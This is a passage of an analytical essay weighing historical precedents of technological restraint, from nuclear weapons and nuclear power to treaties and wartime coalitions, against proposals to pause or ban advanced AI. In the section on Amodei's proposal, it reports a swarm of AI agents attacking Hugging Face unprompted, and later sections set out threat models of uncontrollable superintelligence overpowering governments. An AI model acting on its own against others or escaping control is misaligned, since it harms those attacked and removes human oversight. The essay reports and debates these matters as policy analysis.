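# What Past Restraint over Technologies Implies for Forgoing Advanced AI

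## What is being compared, and what a precedent can show

Governments, armies and companies have sometimes decided against technologies they could have built. The United States never built the ten-gigaton bomb that the physicist Edward Teller planned. States gave up most of the thirty-odd nuclear weapons programmes they started or considered. Matthijs Maas, who writes on law and AI, collected these and many other cases in *Paths Untaken* (Verfassungsblog, 2022). People who want to halt, slow or limit advanced AI cite such cases as evidence that this could be done. Critics answer that none of the abandoned technologies was much like AI, and a third group thinks the history supports limits on particular abilities and uses more than a general stop. "Advanced AI" here means general-purpose systems well beyond today's, up to and including superintelligence, which is AI that outperforms humans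 at nearly all cognitive tasks.

An AI model of the kind behind ChatGPT is, in practice, a very large file of numbers, called weights, that determine how it responds to what a user enters. Training sets the weights. Software runs a vast quantity of text through the model, measures how badly the model predicted each next word, adjusts the weights slightly, and repeats. Later rounds of training reward the model for finishing tasks, such as writing code that runs. Inference is running the model after training, which happens every time somebody asks it a question. Compute is the arithmetic that training and inference require, nearly all of it done on specialised chips in data centres. Training compute is the total number of operations used to train one model, counted in FLOP. Training a leading model takes a huge data centre weeks or months, but anyone who gets hold of the finished weights can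 copy them like any other file and run them on far less hardware.

In July more than 1,100 employees of the leading AI companies, including Anthropic's chief executive and OpenAI's chief scientist, signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing automated AI development, meaning AI research carried out by AI. They wanted the ability to slow development but did not ask anyone to stop, as The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* pointed out. Some were unsure that slowing down would help. Danny Sawyer of Google wrote that deliberate pacing would be extremely difficult and might do more harm than good, but he signed because he prefers having a plan to panicking.

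Two months later, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). He argued that a pause would have made little sense in 2023 because the models were too weak for anyone to learn much about the dangers from them. Current models are worth studying, and he thinks an extra year or two spent on alignment (getting systems to do what their makers intend) could greatly reduce the risk. He was persuaded by two developments. AI had begun to speed up the building of AI, and a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked the company Hugging Face without anyone asking them to. He proposed giving outside evaluators employee-like access to every leading laboratory, then coordinating among companies in democracies, then trying to coordinate with authoritarian governments. He cited bank supervisors who work alongside a bank's own staff, which is a precedent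 for oversight rather than for giving up a technology.

The argument had sharpened by the end of November. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", although Anthropic had by then delayed a training run by at least six weeks. A day later the forecaster Lifland replied, in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (2026), that the situation called for a pause. The Trump administration has opposed slowing down. Democrats won the November midterm elections, and NDTV's *Could AI Development Finally Slow Down After Blue Sweep?* (2026) described investors' fears of tighter control, but a Democratic bill to pause the construction of new data centres has not become law.

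### What "forgoing" could mean

People who talk about giving up advanced AI have at least four different things in mind.

A permanent ban is the most drastic form of restraint. The computer scientist Bill Joy proposed something close to it in 2000, which he called relinquishment. Maas notes that even people who hope for great long-run benefits from AI might favour a permanent ban if they thought safe alignment was nearly impossible.

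A long halt would stop all growth in general AI capability for years, with the intention of resuming later. Lifland wants something close to this. He would pause AI research and development as soon as possible, then slow it for many years under an international deal, until developers know with high confidence how to build dangerous systems safely. If negotiation failed and China kept racing, he would want the United States to resume, as slowly as it could without losing the race.

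Slowing AI development delays advanced AI without ruling it out. Amodei's November proposal includes a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days during which a company may not use a significantly better model to improve later ones. Lifland's group estimates, with wide uncertainty, that such a rule would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months.

The last option is to limit only some systems and leave other AI work unrestricted. Amodei thinks no company should let models build their own successors, one after another, without human intervention or understanding. Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, who run OpenAI, suggest in the company's *People must remain in control of the future* that it keep building smarter AI but restrict how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Altman added that the limits could rise over time, according to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises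 AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026).

Only the permanent ban is forgoing in the strict sense of restraint that the parties intend to last, though a lasting limit on some systems forgoes those systems. A slower pace is delay, and a long halt could turn out to be either, depending on whether the condition for ending it is ever met. This distinction matters when drawing on precedents, because a treaty that permanently ended a weapons programme is poor evidence about a 90-day waiting period, and a successful short delay is even poorer evidence that a ban could last fifty years.

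Restraint here means deciding not to develop, build or use a technology that the actor could have pursued and had some reason to want. Dropping a project because it did not work does not count, since nobody gave anything up.

The line is hard to apply. In the early 1990s DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, ended a ten-year programme to develop "machines that think" and moved the money to more applied computing, such as modelling nuclear explosions. Maas lists this among deliberate decisions not to pursue a technology, but it looks at least as much like a judgement that the money would do more good elsewhere. Some of his other candidates fall outside the definition altogether. Weavers went five thousand years without the flying shuttle because nobody thought of it, not because they decided against it. Maas also warns against overlooking real restraint. When a state drops a promising weapon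 out of caution, later observers tend to assume that it could never have worked, and that the state would otherwise have raced to build it. He thinks normative concerns about risk, treaty commitments or public pressure did decide a few cases, and this modest claim is probably right.

### Four ways in which AI is said to differ

The case against using these precedents rests mostly on four features of AI.

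AI has commercial value at every stage of development. An AI company sells subscriptions to this year's model while it trains the next, whereas a ten-gigaton bomb had no consumer market. Maas lists the lack of profitable products along the way among the factors that made past restraint easier. The historian Ferguson (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security*, estimates that markets may have to finance up to $9 trillion in capital spending over five years.

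AI's inputs are also diffuse, but only partly. A nuclear weapon needs highly enriched uranium or plutonium, and few facilities can make either. An AI developer needs electricity, data, programmers and chips, which hospitals and film studios use too. But Ferguson's own list of constraints on the AI race includes the small number of advanced chip factories and lithography machines, and elite engineers, whom he counts in the hundreds.

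AI is also dual-use, meaning it has both peaceful and harmful applications. A model that can find a flaw in a bank's software for the bank to repair can find the same flaw for a thief. Dawn Song, a researcher at Meta, wrote in her comment on *Pacing the Frontier* that leading AI agents can already discover and exploit real vulnerabilities. Nuclear technology is dual-use too, but an inspector can tell a power station from a warhead, whereas the same AI model file may be both useful and dangerous.

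Finally, AI progress is incremental. Each model is somewhat better than the last, and nothing marks the next version as the one to forgo, whereas the first atomic test in 1945 was either going to produce a nuclear explosion or not. Amodei makes this point about AI that improves AI, in a passage that Lifland quotes. Companies have for years used models for the mundane task of writing code to filter training data, and any rule has to draw a line somewhere between that and a model building its own successor with nobody involved.

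The four are claims about what made earlier restraint work. None of them makes restraint impossible by definition, and each could be true of AI but matter less than its proponents think.

### Three uses of a precedent

A past case can show that something is possible. Maas's list includes a 250-year firearms ban under Japan's Tokugawa shogunate. If a government really did hold back a useful weapon for that long, this one case refutes the claim that nobody ever gives up a military advantage. It doesn't show that AI companies in the United States could do the same, because their situation is very different. The shogunate governed a country at peace and largely closed to foreigners. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces a passage in which Amodei estimates that the American AI companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

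A second use of precedent is to estimate how often actors who could develop a technology choose not to. States abandoned most of the 31 to 38 nuclear weapons programmes they undertook or considered, which is encouraging, but nine states still have the bomb. If one reckless developer of superintelligence would be enough for catastrophe, the relevant base rate is how often every developer stopped, rather than what share of them did.

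A worse problem with base rates is how the cases are selected. Suppose a historian lists twenty dangerous technologies that somebody gave up. If governments and firms seriously considered twenty-five such technologies over the period, restraint is normal. If they considered two thousand, it is rare. The list would be the same either way, so a list of successes cannot give a rate, however long it is. Maas worries about the opposite bias, that observers underestimate restraint because people remember the weapons that appeared and the treaties that failed but overlook the machines that were never built. I see no reason to doubt either effect.

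 Without a count of the technologies that people considered and then went on to build, nobody can say which is larger.

The third use is as evidence of a mechanism, which means asking why restraint held and whether the same cause operates in the new case. Control over fissile material, the uranium and plutonium that can sustain a chain reaction, made nuclear weapons harder to acquire, so perhaps control over advanced chips could do the same for AI. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reports that Girish Sastry and colleagues developed this idea in 2024 and also identified two weaknesses in it. Chips are harder to detect because they are not radioactive, and the release of trained weights has no direct nuclear parallel. This is the most demanding of the three uses to argue for, but it is the only one that can provide evidence about which kind of restraint might work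 for AI.

### The nuclear analogy

The nuclear precedent comes up most often. Signatories of the July letter raised it unprompted. One compared AI to splitting the atom, and another compared AI that improves AI to a runaway chain reaction. Sophia Hatz, a peace researcher at Uppsala University, reviewed 43 works that draw on nuclear history for lessons about governing AI. She sorted them into four groups: the early years of a transformative technology, international security, international institutions and agreements, and domestic safety rules.

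The critics she cites object that nuclear weapons are a narrow class of military hardware while AI is a general-purpose technology. They add that AI is digital, hard to detect and fast-moving, that private companies dominate its development, and that people disagree about its risks in a way they did not about the bomb's after Hiroshima. Proposals for an AI version of the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear facilities, attract much of this criticism.

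Hatz replies that the nuclear analogy is still useful despite these differences. It gives strategists a vocabulary, as when Dan Hendrycks and colleagues adapt mutual assured destruction into a threat to sabotage any rival's bid for superintelligence. People can also learn from it what fails. And it makes radical proposals more respectable, because serious people in the 1940s proposed handing all dangerous nuclear activity to an international body.

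That is a fair defence of the analogy as a tool for thinking, but it does little to show whether anyone could forgo advanced AI, because a vocabulary and a wider imagination provide no information about the odds. The sample also has a selection effect, since Hatz included works that engage closely with a nuclear case and make recommendations for AI, and writers who think the comparison worthless had little chance of being included. She acknowledges, as do several of the writers she reviews, that there was only one nuclear age and nobody can rerun it with different choices.

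Hatz's first group comes closest to the question of forgoing, and its lessons are mostly discouraging. The physicist Leó Szilárd tried to keep fission research secret before the bomb existed, but Katja Grace judged his success limited or ambiguous at best. The Baruch Plan of 1946, which would have had states surrender the technology to an international authority, failed. Benjamin Boudreaux and colleagues attribute the failure to a Soviet belief that the plan would cement American dominance. They argue that the later treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons became possible only once the superpowers were vulnerable to each other. By contrast, Hatz found the writers on domestic safety regulation quite optimistic, but they were asking how to run a technology safely once it exists.

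Ferguson relies on the same later period when he calls for a détente between the United States and China based on AI arms control. The treaties limiting nuclear tests, arsenals and proliferation came after the Cuban Missile Crisis. So the nuclear record is decent evidence that rivals can cap and contain a weapon they already have and fear, but much weaker evidence that they would agree never to build it.

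## The view that precedents show advanced AI could be forgone

People who hold this view argue that competition between companies and states does not make a halt impossible, though few of them think one would be easy to arrange. They point to how often people have forgone technologies within their reach.

### Maas's survey of abandoned technologies

Maas has the longest list. In comments on an online forum, he put it at about 160 candidate cases and said that many needed much more investigation. He counts generously, including technologies that arrived late and ones that actors rejected or built and then abandoned, whether the actors chose this alone, agreed it with others or had no choice. He also gave each case subjective scores for how strong the restraint was and how far it might carry over to AI.

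In his Verfassungsblog essay, he gives varied reasons why technologies were abandoned or delayed. Treaties ended the weather-control programmes of the Vietnam era. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union all dropped "death dust", radioactive material for use as a weapon, although an attempt to ban it by treaty had failed. English investors ignored mechanised sawmills for centuries because they wrongly believed that Parliament had outlawed them. Infighting delayed India's bomb and the first Soviet intercontinental missiles, and a Soviet committee stopped OGAS, an early relative of the internet. Even neural networks, the basis of today's AI models, may have been delayed by decades because hardware and early funding favoured a rival approach.

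This variety helps Maas's case, because it means a technology can stall without a worldwide treaty. Budget committees, domestic law and the choices of a few institutions have also stalled technologies. But some of these causes, such as investors misreading the law, can't be planned, so they are no use to anyone who wants to stop a technology deliberately.

Maas also claims that many people at the time thought these technologies were inevitable, and that the record of restraint is better than they expected. If he is right, people today should be less confident that somebody will build superintelligence. It is hard to say how much less, because he doesn't say who predicted what. The selection problem applies here too, since a list of unbuilt technologies leaves out the physicists who correctly expected somebody to build an atomic bomb.

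### The objection from cost and performance

Some of the 160 may simply have been bad products. Electric cars had as large a share of the American market as petrol cars in the 1900s, and Maas attributes their decline to a feeling that petrol cars were more masculine and better suited to touring. One reader of the essay found this very hard to believe, because for most of the century batteries could not compete with a petrol engine. Another replied that nobody can separate the two explanations, since electric cars seemed feminine partly because they had a short range and no hand crank. That may be true, but it weakens Maas's case, because a car that lost customers over its short range is a poor example of restraint.

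Maas concedes much of this. He writes that some actors stopped because they thought the technology was unworkable, too expensive or redundant, and he lists cost alongside risk as a reason for abandoning nuclear-powered aircraft. That leaves the few cases he attributes to normative concerns.

The research group AI Impacts avoids most of the problem by using a stricter test. Its *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?* looks for actors who had a strong incentive to develop or use a technology but held back or hesitated because concern about harm to other people, or harm in the distant future, outweighed the incentive. AI Impacts has investigated cases including nuclear power, vaccine trials that deliberately infect volunteers, and geoengineering, which it values at a trillion dollars a year or more by mid-century.

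The few cases that remain show that restraint happens, but they give less reason to expect it of AI. According to Maas, technologies were easier to drop when a single institution controlled the whole line of development or when the public disliked them, and he thinks AI has these features weakly or not at all. He recommends restraint as a backup strategy that deserves research.

### Preventing an invention and stopping its spread

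Jeffrey Heninger, who carried out the AI Impacts case studies, offers a reason why stopping might work, which Maas's list lacks. His essay *muddling along is more likely than dystopia* starts by imagining that someone in 1978 was told the United States would build no new nuclear power plants until 2023. That person might have guessed that the cause would be a war, an economic collapse or a police state. Instead, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission tightened its rules until new plants were unprofitable. The rules applied only in the United States, but Heninger thinks they slowed research everywhere, and he says that countries that still build reactors use designs from before 1970.

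His explanation is that most of the new work in any industry comes from one city or a few. Such a cluster needs educated people, capital, the rule of law, a prospect of profit and a culture that encourages experiment, and few countries can supply all of these. A cluster destroyed by regulation usually doesn't reappear elsewhere. Copying an invention is much easier than creating it, because the copier already knows that it works and can use existing designs and skills. Heninger concludes that governments can prevent an invention far more easily than they can stop its spread.

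One of Heninger's examples is the atomic bomb. About ten states have it, but he counts only the United States and France as having developed it independently. That count depends on how much help from spies and allies disqualifies a programme, though most later programmes did draw on earlier ones. He also cites the COVID-19 pandemic, when Russia and China loosened their rules and approved vaccines before Western countries did, but he says those vaccines were less effective because the best medical research was still in the West.

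If AI works the same way, stopping a few leading laboratories would stop most progress. Heninger expects improvements in algorithms to slow as well, since money and talent would move to other industries. He admits that people can do AI research remotely and send the results anywhere as software, but argues that governments can regulate researchers where they live, along with the hardware they need.

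China is the obvious difficulty because it is already one of the few countries that can work at the frontier. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) estimates that an American pause would last about six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up, and that a joint American and Chinese halt, unenforced elsewhere, might last a couple of years. These figures measure the time others would need to reach the point where the leaders stopped. Going further would require invention, which Heninger thinks most countries do badly, and nobody knows how long that would take. His argument therefore supports a deal between the United States and China much better than it supports American restraint alone.

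This argument also stops working once the invention exists. After a company has trained a dangerous model, the task is to stop it from spreading, and its weights are easier to copy than a reactor. Scher and colleagues want a halt before that point partly because a government would otherwise have to control how people run models as well as how they train them.

A commenter on Heninger's essay pointed out a weakness in the nuclear power comparison. A company can train and sell an AI system within a year and probably recover its costs a few years later, while a reactor takes far longer to pay off. Politicians who want strict rules for AI would be taking away a benefit that voters and investors can already see.

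### Rivals against a shared threat

Heninger's account gives a reason a halt might last, but rival governments would first have to agree to one. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit whose researchers expect superintelligence built with current methods to kill everyone, has drafted an agreement under which the United States and China would lead a worldwide halt. MIRI's *The Coalition* (2025) discusses why the two countries would join.

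Writers on AI usually compare such proposals to nuclear non-proliferation. MIRI thinks this comparison misleads people about their purpose. Non-proliferation lets some states keep nuclear weapons and tries to deny them to others, above all to terrorists and reckless governments. Under MIRI's agreement, nobody would have superintelligence, including the superpowers. MIRI prefers to compare the agreement to a military coalition that rivals form against an urgent common enemy.

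It gives seven examples. Athens and Sparta, which were competing to dominate Greece, joined forces against Persia in 481 BC. Spain and Venice were rivals in the Mediterranean before they fought the Ottomans together at Lepanto in 1571. Britain and France fought Russia together in the Crimea 39 years after the Napoleonic Wars ended. Russia and Japan were on the same side in the First World War nine years after fighting each other. In the Second World War, the Western powers allied with the Soviet Union, and the Chinese Nationalists and Communists suspended a civil war to resist Japan. Most recently, the United States and Iran both fought Islamic State in Iraq.

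MIRI notes that rivals in these cases cooperated without trusting or liking each other. They also spent enormous sums, with the United States devoting more than 40% of its annual GDP to the Second World War at the peak, though MIRI expects a halt to cost far less. MIRI also distinguishes a coalition, which sets out to defeat its enemy, from an alliance such as NATO, which tries to deter one. It thinks deterrence would fail against superintelligence because some powerful people want it badly enough to accept any risk, so the coalition would have to make building it impossible. In MIRI's view, Washington and Beijing need not be equally convinced of the danger. It imagines one being fairly confident that superintelligence would kill everyone, while the other has enough doubt to hesitate.

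MIRI still uses the nuclear comparison, and its *Summary* (2026) introduces the same draft by likening it to the non-proliferation agreements. The two comparisons are compatible if non-proliferation is the precedent for the methods, such as export controls and monitoring, and the wartime coalitions are the precedent for the motive.

The coalition essay acknowledges that the threat from AI may not be clear, external or even possible to defeat, but replies that it will become clearer with time. History suggests, however, that rivals are slow to see a shared threat clearly. Stalin signed a pact with Hitler in 1939 and joined the Allies only when Germany invaded the Soviet Union. Chiang Kai-shek, the Nationalist leader, agreed to stop fighting the Communists only after his own generals kidnapped him, five years after Japan occupied Manchuria. MIRI needs its coalition to form even earlier, before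 the enemy exists. Both governments in that coalition might also hope to own the superintelligence, whereas Athens could never have hoped to own the Persian army.

### Whether any state would gain

Andrea Miotti, who founded the campaign group ControlAI, argues that this hope is an illusion. In *Superintelligent AI is an extinction risk. We must ban it*, he describes superintelligence as swarms of autonomous systems that no human can control. They could overpower governments and their security services, so the country that built them would lose its sovereignty along with every other country. He wants strong countries to ban superintelligence at home, sign agreements with each other, and deter anyone else from building it, using the West's hold over the chip supply to check compliance. He does not want a global regulator, and he would leave other AI development alone, including for defence.

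If Miotti is right, one difference between AI and nuclear weapons favours restraint. *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?* (Scher, 2025) argues that a nuclear arsenal gives its owner an advantage over its enemies, while a superintelligence with the wrong goals would kill its owner too. States ought to find it easier to give up such a system than to give up nuclear weapons.

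But Miotti reaches his conclusion by making uncontrollability part of the definition, and a head of government won't know in advance whether a system is controllable. Even supporters of a halt acknowledge that superintelligence could attract states. The British peer Lord Hunt, in *Why we need a moratorium on superintelligence research*, says that no nation has an interest in losing control of its military systems, but grants that the major powers have a clear incentive to seek a decisive advantage. In Clearer Thinking's *Could an international agreement protect us from dangerous AI?* (2026), MIRI's chief executive, Malo Bourgon, said that a steerable superintelligence would probably give its owner such an advantage, and that states might find this very attractive.

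Much therefore depends on how likely a leader thinks losing control is. If the leader is certain of it, Miotti's argument holds. A leader who puts the chance at 10% sees a 90% chance of gaining a large advantage, and also has to consider what happens if a rival builds advanced AI first. Scher and colleagues think a 10% chance of extinction should stop anyone. Perhaps it should, but they also report that Amodei has put the chance of a civilisation-scale catastrophe at 10–25%, and that Elon Musk has indicated he joined the race because it would happen without him. Both men believed in the danger and kept building. An agreement that bound everyone would remove Musk's reason, which suggests that leaders would have to trust each other to comply as well as believe in the danger.

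### What the view has to assume

The whole case depends on leaders becoming convinced of the danger, but most of the precedents involve leaders who already were. The coalitions show what rivals do once they recognise a threat, but they offer little evidence about whether leaders will accept a warning that rests mainly on argument. The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which Scher also cites, is more useful here because governments restricted ozone-depleting chemicals largely on scientific evidence and before the worst harm occurred. Scher points out, however, that people do not yet universally regard AI as dangerous, unlike nuclear, chemical and biological weapons.

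Some legislators have begun to push for restraint. *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI* (Perrigo, 2026) describes bills in the United States and Britain that seek a ban. According to Miotti, more than 70 British parliamentarians publicly backed his group's bill within three days of an Anthropic engineer's resignation over the danger. In *Senator Bernie Sanders urges Trump, Xi to 'hit the brakes' on AI* (Zee News, 2026), Sanders called on the two presidents to negotiate a treaty. But the presidents, not legislators, would have to sign it, and Trump's administration opposes even slowing down.

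The premise that only a few actors matter has better historical support, including Heninger's clusters and the small number of states that have built nuclear weapons. Scher and colleagues add that probably only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to advance frontier AI. But they warn that more places will be able to do dangerous work as hardware spreads, so even if the premise is true now, it may not be in ten years.

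Finally, supporters assume that restraint need not be permanent. MIRI wants a halt that could run for decades and end when the world can build superintelligence safely. Heninger finds pauses of about fifty years in the record and considers them useful evidence about a pause of a hundred years, but not of a thousand. The seven coalitions MIRI cites were much shorter. By MIRI's dates, the longest lasted ten years and three lasted about two. There is also little precedent for ending restraint on agreed terms. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) examines arms-control and environmental treaties, from the Washington Naval Treaty to the Paris Agreement, and finds none that sets conditions for ending the whole treaty once its purpose has been achieved.

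The long pauses and the cooperation between enemies mostly come from different cases. No rival army stood to benefit when the United States stopped building reactors, and the wartime allies did not need to stay allied for fifty years. Two Cold War treaties come closer to what MIRI and Miotti want. In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to forgo nationwide missile defences, and the agreement lasted thirty years before the United States withdrew. Both also joined the 1972 convention banning biological weapons, but the Soviet Union kept developing them in secret.

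## The view that precedents do not reach advanced AI

Critics of the precedents would dismiss both those Cold War treaties. They argue that states give up only what they can do without, and that every state and company will need advanced AI. Some go further and hold that nobody really chooses which technologies humanity develops.

### Mechanize's argument

The founders of Mechanize, a start-up that wants to automate the whole economy, hold the boldest version of this view. In *The future of AI is already written*, Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) argue that physical constraints and economic incentives have largely fixed the course of civilisation, and that people will develop roughly the same technologies in roughly the same order whatever they decide now. The essay compares humanity to a stream running into a valley, and a ban to a barrier that delays the water but does not stop it from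 reaching the valley floor.

Part of their evidence is that inventors often make the same discovery at the same time. In 1886 Charles Martin Hall in the United States and Paul Héroult in France independently found the same way to smelt aluminium. Frank Whittle in Britain and Hans von Ohain in Germany first ran their jet engines within about a month of each other in 1937. Lawyers for Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray filed papers for almost identical telephones on the same day in 1876. Barnett and his co-founders see the same pattern in AI. They estimate that enough computing power to train a model like GPT-4 first existed around 2020, and OpenAI trained GPT-4 in 2022.

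The founders also point to similarities between societies that developed without contact. When Hernán Cortés reached Mexico in 1519, he found a civilisation that had developed apart from his own for more than 10,000 years, yet it had irrigation, street grids, currency, tax officials and a professional army. The founders infer that a problem often has only one efficient solution.

Proponents of this view argue that apparent cases of restraint depended on the availability of substitutes. Americans could nearly end nuclear power because coal, oil, gas and dams generated electricity at a similar price. Nuclear weapons had no such substitute, and many countries built and stockpiled them despite international efforts to stop their spread. Other controls failed too. Catholic monarchies licensed and censored printers but could not hold back Protestantism. Britain banned exports of industrial machinery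 in the early nineteenth century, but smugglers took the designs abroad. In the 1990s the United States classed strong encryption as a munition, and the policy collapsed within five years.

They concede that human cloning looks like a real exception, but argue that it would take decades or centuries to give anyone a competitive advantage and has been feasible for only about one generation. AI, they argue, would bring gains quickly and in almost every industry, so a country that refused it would soon fall behind. They also doubt that companies will stop at tools that assist workers, because a better vacuum still needs a cleaner in the room, while a factory can make a thousand robots to clean a thousand rooms.

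The essay ends by inviting software engineers to apply for jobs at Mechanize. The company sells automation, so it gains if engineers believe that refusing to work on it would change nothing. That doesn't make the argument wrong, and the founders know the field well. Fortune reported that all three had worked at Epoch AI, a non-profit that tracks AI progress and that Besiroglu co-founded. But their examples support a weaker conclusion than the one they draw.

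The printing, machinery and encryption cases all concern the spread of existing technologies. Heninger, who thinks spread is harder to stop than invention, would expect those controls to fail. The simultaneous discoveries concern invention, but nobody was trying to stop aluminium, jet engines or telephones. They show that stopping one inventor achieves little. That is a good argument against one company pausing alone, but a much weaker one against a halt that covers everybody. Even nuclear weapons fit the theory only partly, since states gave up most of their programmes.

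### Drago's reply

Luke Drago also has a commercial interest, because his company, Workshop Labs, builds AI meant to work for individual people and keep them in the economy. In *Technocalvinism*, Drago (2025) answers Mechanize point by point and compares its outlook to the Calvinist doctrine that God decided before anyone was born who would be saved.

Drago starts with the wheel, which Barnett and his co-founders list among the inventions that separate civilisations all developed. People in Mesoamerica put wheels on toys but never used them for transport, although the Maya built paved roads, one of them more than sixty miles long. Some historians attribute this to a lack of animals to pull carts. Drago replies that people could have pushed carts or wheelbarrows, and that the Incas had llamas but loaded cargo onto the animals' backs.

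Drago's better objection is that Mechanize changes its claim halfway through its essay. Mechanize first claims that technologies appear almost spontaneously once the conditions are right. When it discusses nuclear power and cloning, it claims only that technologies offering an overwhelming advantage are inevitable. Drago calls the result unfalsifiable. If people go without a technology, Mechanize can always say that its advantage must not have been overwhelming.

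He then lists technologies that people deliberately sped up. Governments subsidised renewable energy for years before it could compete with coal. The United States reached the Moon long before there would have been commercial demand for the trip. AI itself benefited from choices that did not maximise profit. Google published the transformer, the design behind today's language models, and OpenAI began as a non-profit funded by donors.

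Most of these cases show that people can speed up a technology, which is not restraint. The Mesoamerican wheel shows that people can leave a technology unused, but this is not restraint either, because no one appears to have considered using carts and decided against it. Renewable energy is the most useful of Drago's examples, since it suggests that governments can deliberately create a substitute for a technology that lacks one. For most of the twentieth century nothing could replace fossil fuels at a reasonable price, and Drago says that renewables now can.

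Drago hopes to do the same for AI. His candidates include highly capable systems for narrow tasks, such as AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, and personal models that represent one user. He admits that he cannot guarantee they would compete with fully autonomous agents. He also argues that Mechanize would not need to recruit if its success were certain, but this misses the point, because its founders openly say they want to make the inevitable happen sooner. His argument about the shortage of talent is more convincing. He says Meta offered one researcher a billion dollars and had to raise the offer after being refused. When talent is that scarce, a few hundred people declining to take part could cause a real delay.

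### "Eventually" and "whatever we do"

Mechanize's founders move between claiming that advanced AI will come eventually and claiming that nobody can change when it comes or what form it takes.

The first resembles what the philosopher Nick Bostrom calls the technology completion conjecture. He suggests that unless research effectively stops, people will eventually obtain every important capability that some possible technology could provide. Sandberg, in *Differential Technology Development*, takes the idea seriously, but his examples suggest that technologies can arrive long after they become feasible. Workshops in the 1820s could probably have built most of the mechanical computer that Charles Babbage designed then, but nobody did until 1991. Sandberg also thinks the order of inventions is often a matter of chance. Vaccines, for example, could have come before long ocean voyages, which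 could have spared the Americas terrible epidemics.

Bostrom's conjecture applies only while research continues, so it would not apply under a lasting general halt. Sandberg considers the possibility of world-ending technologies a good reason to try to stop the conjecture from coming true.

He is not optimistic about bans, though. In his survey, they tend to work when a technology needs large, expensive and visible infrastructure, when few people want it, or when a single authority decides. They tend to fail when people can do the work cheaply and out of sight, when the rewards are high, or when many developers and regulators are involved. No ban was completely effective. Training a leading AI model needs large and visible infrastructure, but the rewards are enormous and no single authority is in charge.

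Even a determinist can reject the second claim. *Water Above the Ocean*, a reply to Mechanize by a self-described technodeterminist, points out that although water runs downhill, some ice has stayed frozen for more than a million years. It also compares how countries left the British Empire. Independence was probably inevitable for all of them, but Canada and Australia gained it slowly and peacefully, while India's independence displaced millions of people and killed hundreds of thousands. Jan Kulveit, an AI safety researcher, objects that Mechanize ignores the possibility that humanity will get better at acting together. If it does, past failures to coordinate would be a poor guide to the future.

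No evidence could refute the claim that advanced AI will come eventually, because its defenders can count any period of restraint, however long, as a delay. But the claim barely weakens the case for a temporary halt like the one MIRI proposes.

The claim that nobody can affect a technology's timing or form can be tested, and history shows that it is false. American regulators held back nuclear power for decades. Barnett and colleagues themselves accept that governments may be able to delay a technology or regulate its use.

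The narrower claim that remains, and the one worth testing, is that nobody forgoes a technology that offers a quick, overwhelming advantage and has no substitute. A single clear counterexample would refute it. For the test to be fair, a historian would have to judge the advantage and the substitutes by what decision-makers believed at the time. Otherwise Drago's complaint applies, because any technology that somebody gave up could be judged dispensable in hindsight.

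### Weapons without a substitute

In *International governance of advancing artificial intelligence*, the political scientists Emery-Xu, Jordan and Trager (2024) similarly find no clear example of major powers agreeing to restrict the development of a powerful military technology that had no military substitute. They list about forty arms-control agreements going back to 1868.

Small states have given up powerful weapons, but they can rely on a great power to protect them, and a great power has no comparable protector. Treaties that limit only deployment don't count as precedents either, because a rival can answer a new deployment fairly quickly, while a secret research programme is harder to detect and may leave the other side years behind.

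People who hold this view argue that the two treaties of 1972 gave up little that states wanted. The Biological Weapons Convention banned development, but the weapons could harm the side that used them, and nuclear weapons were a better substitute. British analysts said at the time that germ warfare would add almost nothing to the deterrent effect of a hydrogen bomb. The treaty on missile defences limited only deployment, and only of systems that did not yet work well. When the technology began to look practical, the United States withdrew. Proponents make the same argument about the Outer Space Treaty of 1967, which banned nuclear weapons in orbit, because the superpowers had by then mostly lost interest in putting weapons there.

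The biological case is fair, since the British judgement dates from the period. The missile-defence case is weaker. Emery-Xu and colleagues support it with a historian's 2022 conclusion that such defences would not have changed the strategic balance, but the case depends on whether the American and Soviet governments believed that in 1972.

They also go too far in claiming that their list contains no precedent for verified limits on major powers. The list includes the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, which provided for inspections, and the 1993 Chemical Weapons Convention, which has what they call an intrusive verification regime. Both treaties bound major powers. The claim holds only if those weapons had substitutes, so it depends largely on what counts as a substitute.

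The number of attempts also matters, because a record of no successes is much weaker evidence after two attempts than after fifty. Emery-Xu and his co-authors do not say how many powerful weapons without a substitute there have been, and apart from nuclear weapons it is hard to think of many. A list of treaties would also leave out any project that one government dropped on its own, as happened in many of Maas's cases.

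They do give a reason to expect the pattern to continue. A major power will accept a limit only if it can detect and stop cheating before the balance of power shifts, and it will hesitate to give up a lead. In their view, a cap on AI could even make a race more dangerous by keeping several rivals tied just short of a breakthrough, where each has a reason to cheat.

They think the most feasible arrangement for AI would be one modelled on the nuclear non-proliferation treaty. The few powers allowed to keep the technology would agree on rules for its use and share the economic benefits. MIRI's objection to the non-proliferation comparison applies here, because those powers would still build advanced AI.

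The arrangement might not be safe, either. Once each superpower could strike back after a nuclear attack, one more warhead added little, and the two could agree on limits. But if a better AI system is always worth another risk, members of the club will keep taking risks. The alternatives are verified limits on development or an international monopoly on the technology, similar to the one proposed in the Baruch Plan. Emery-Xu and his co-authors think it is too soon to say which would work best. They also do not treat the lack of a precedent as proof of impossibility, since "intelligent" technology has no precedent either.

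### Treaties that bind one side

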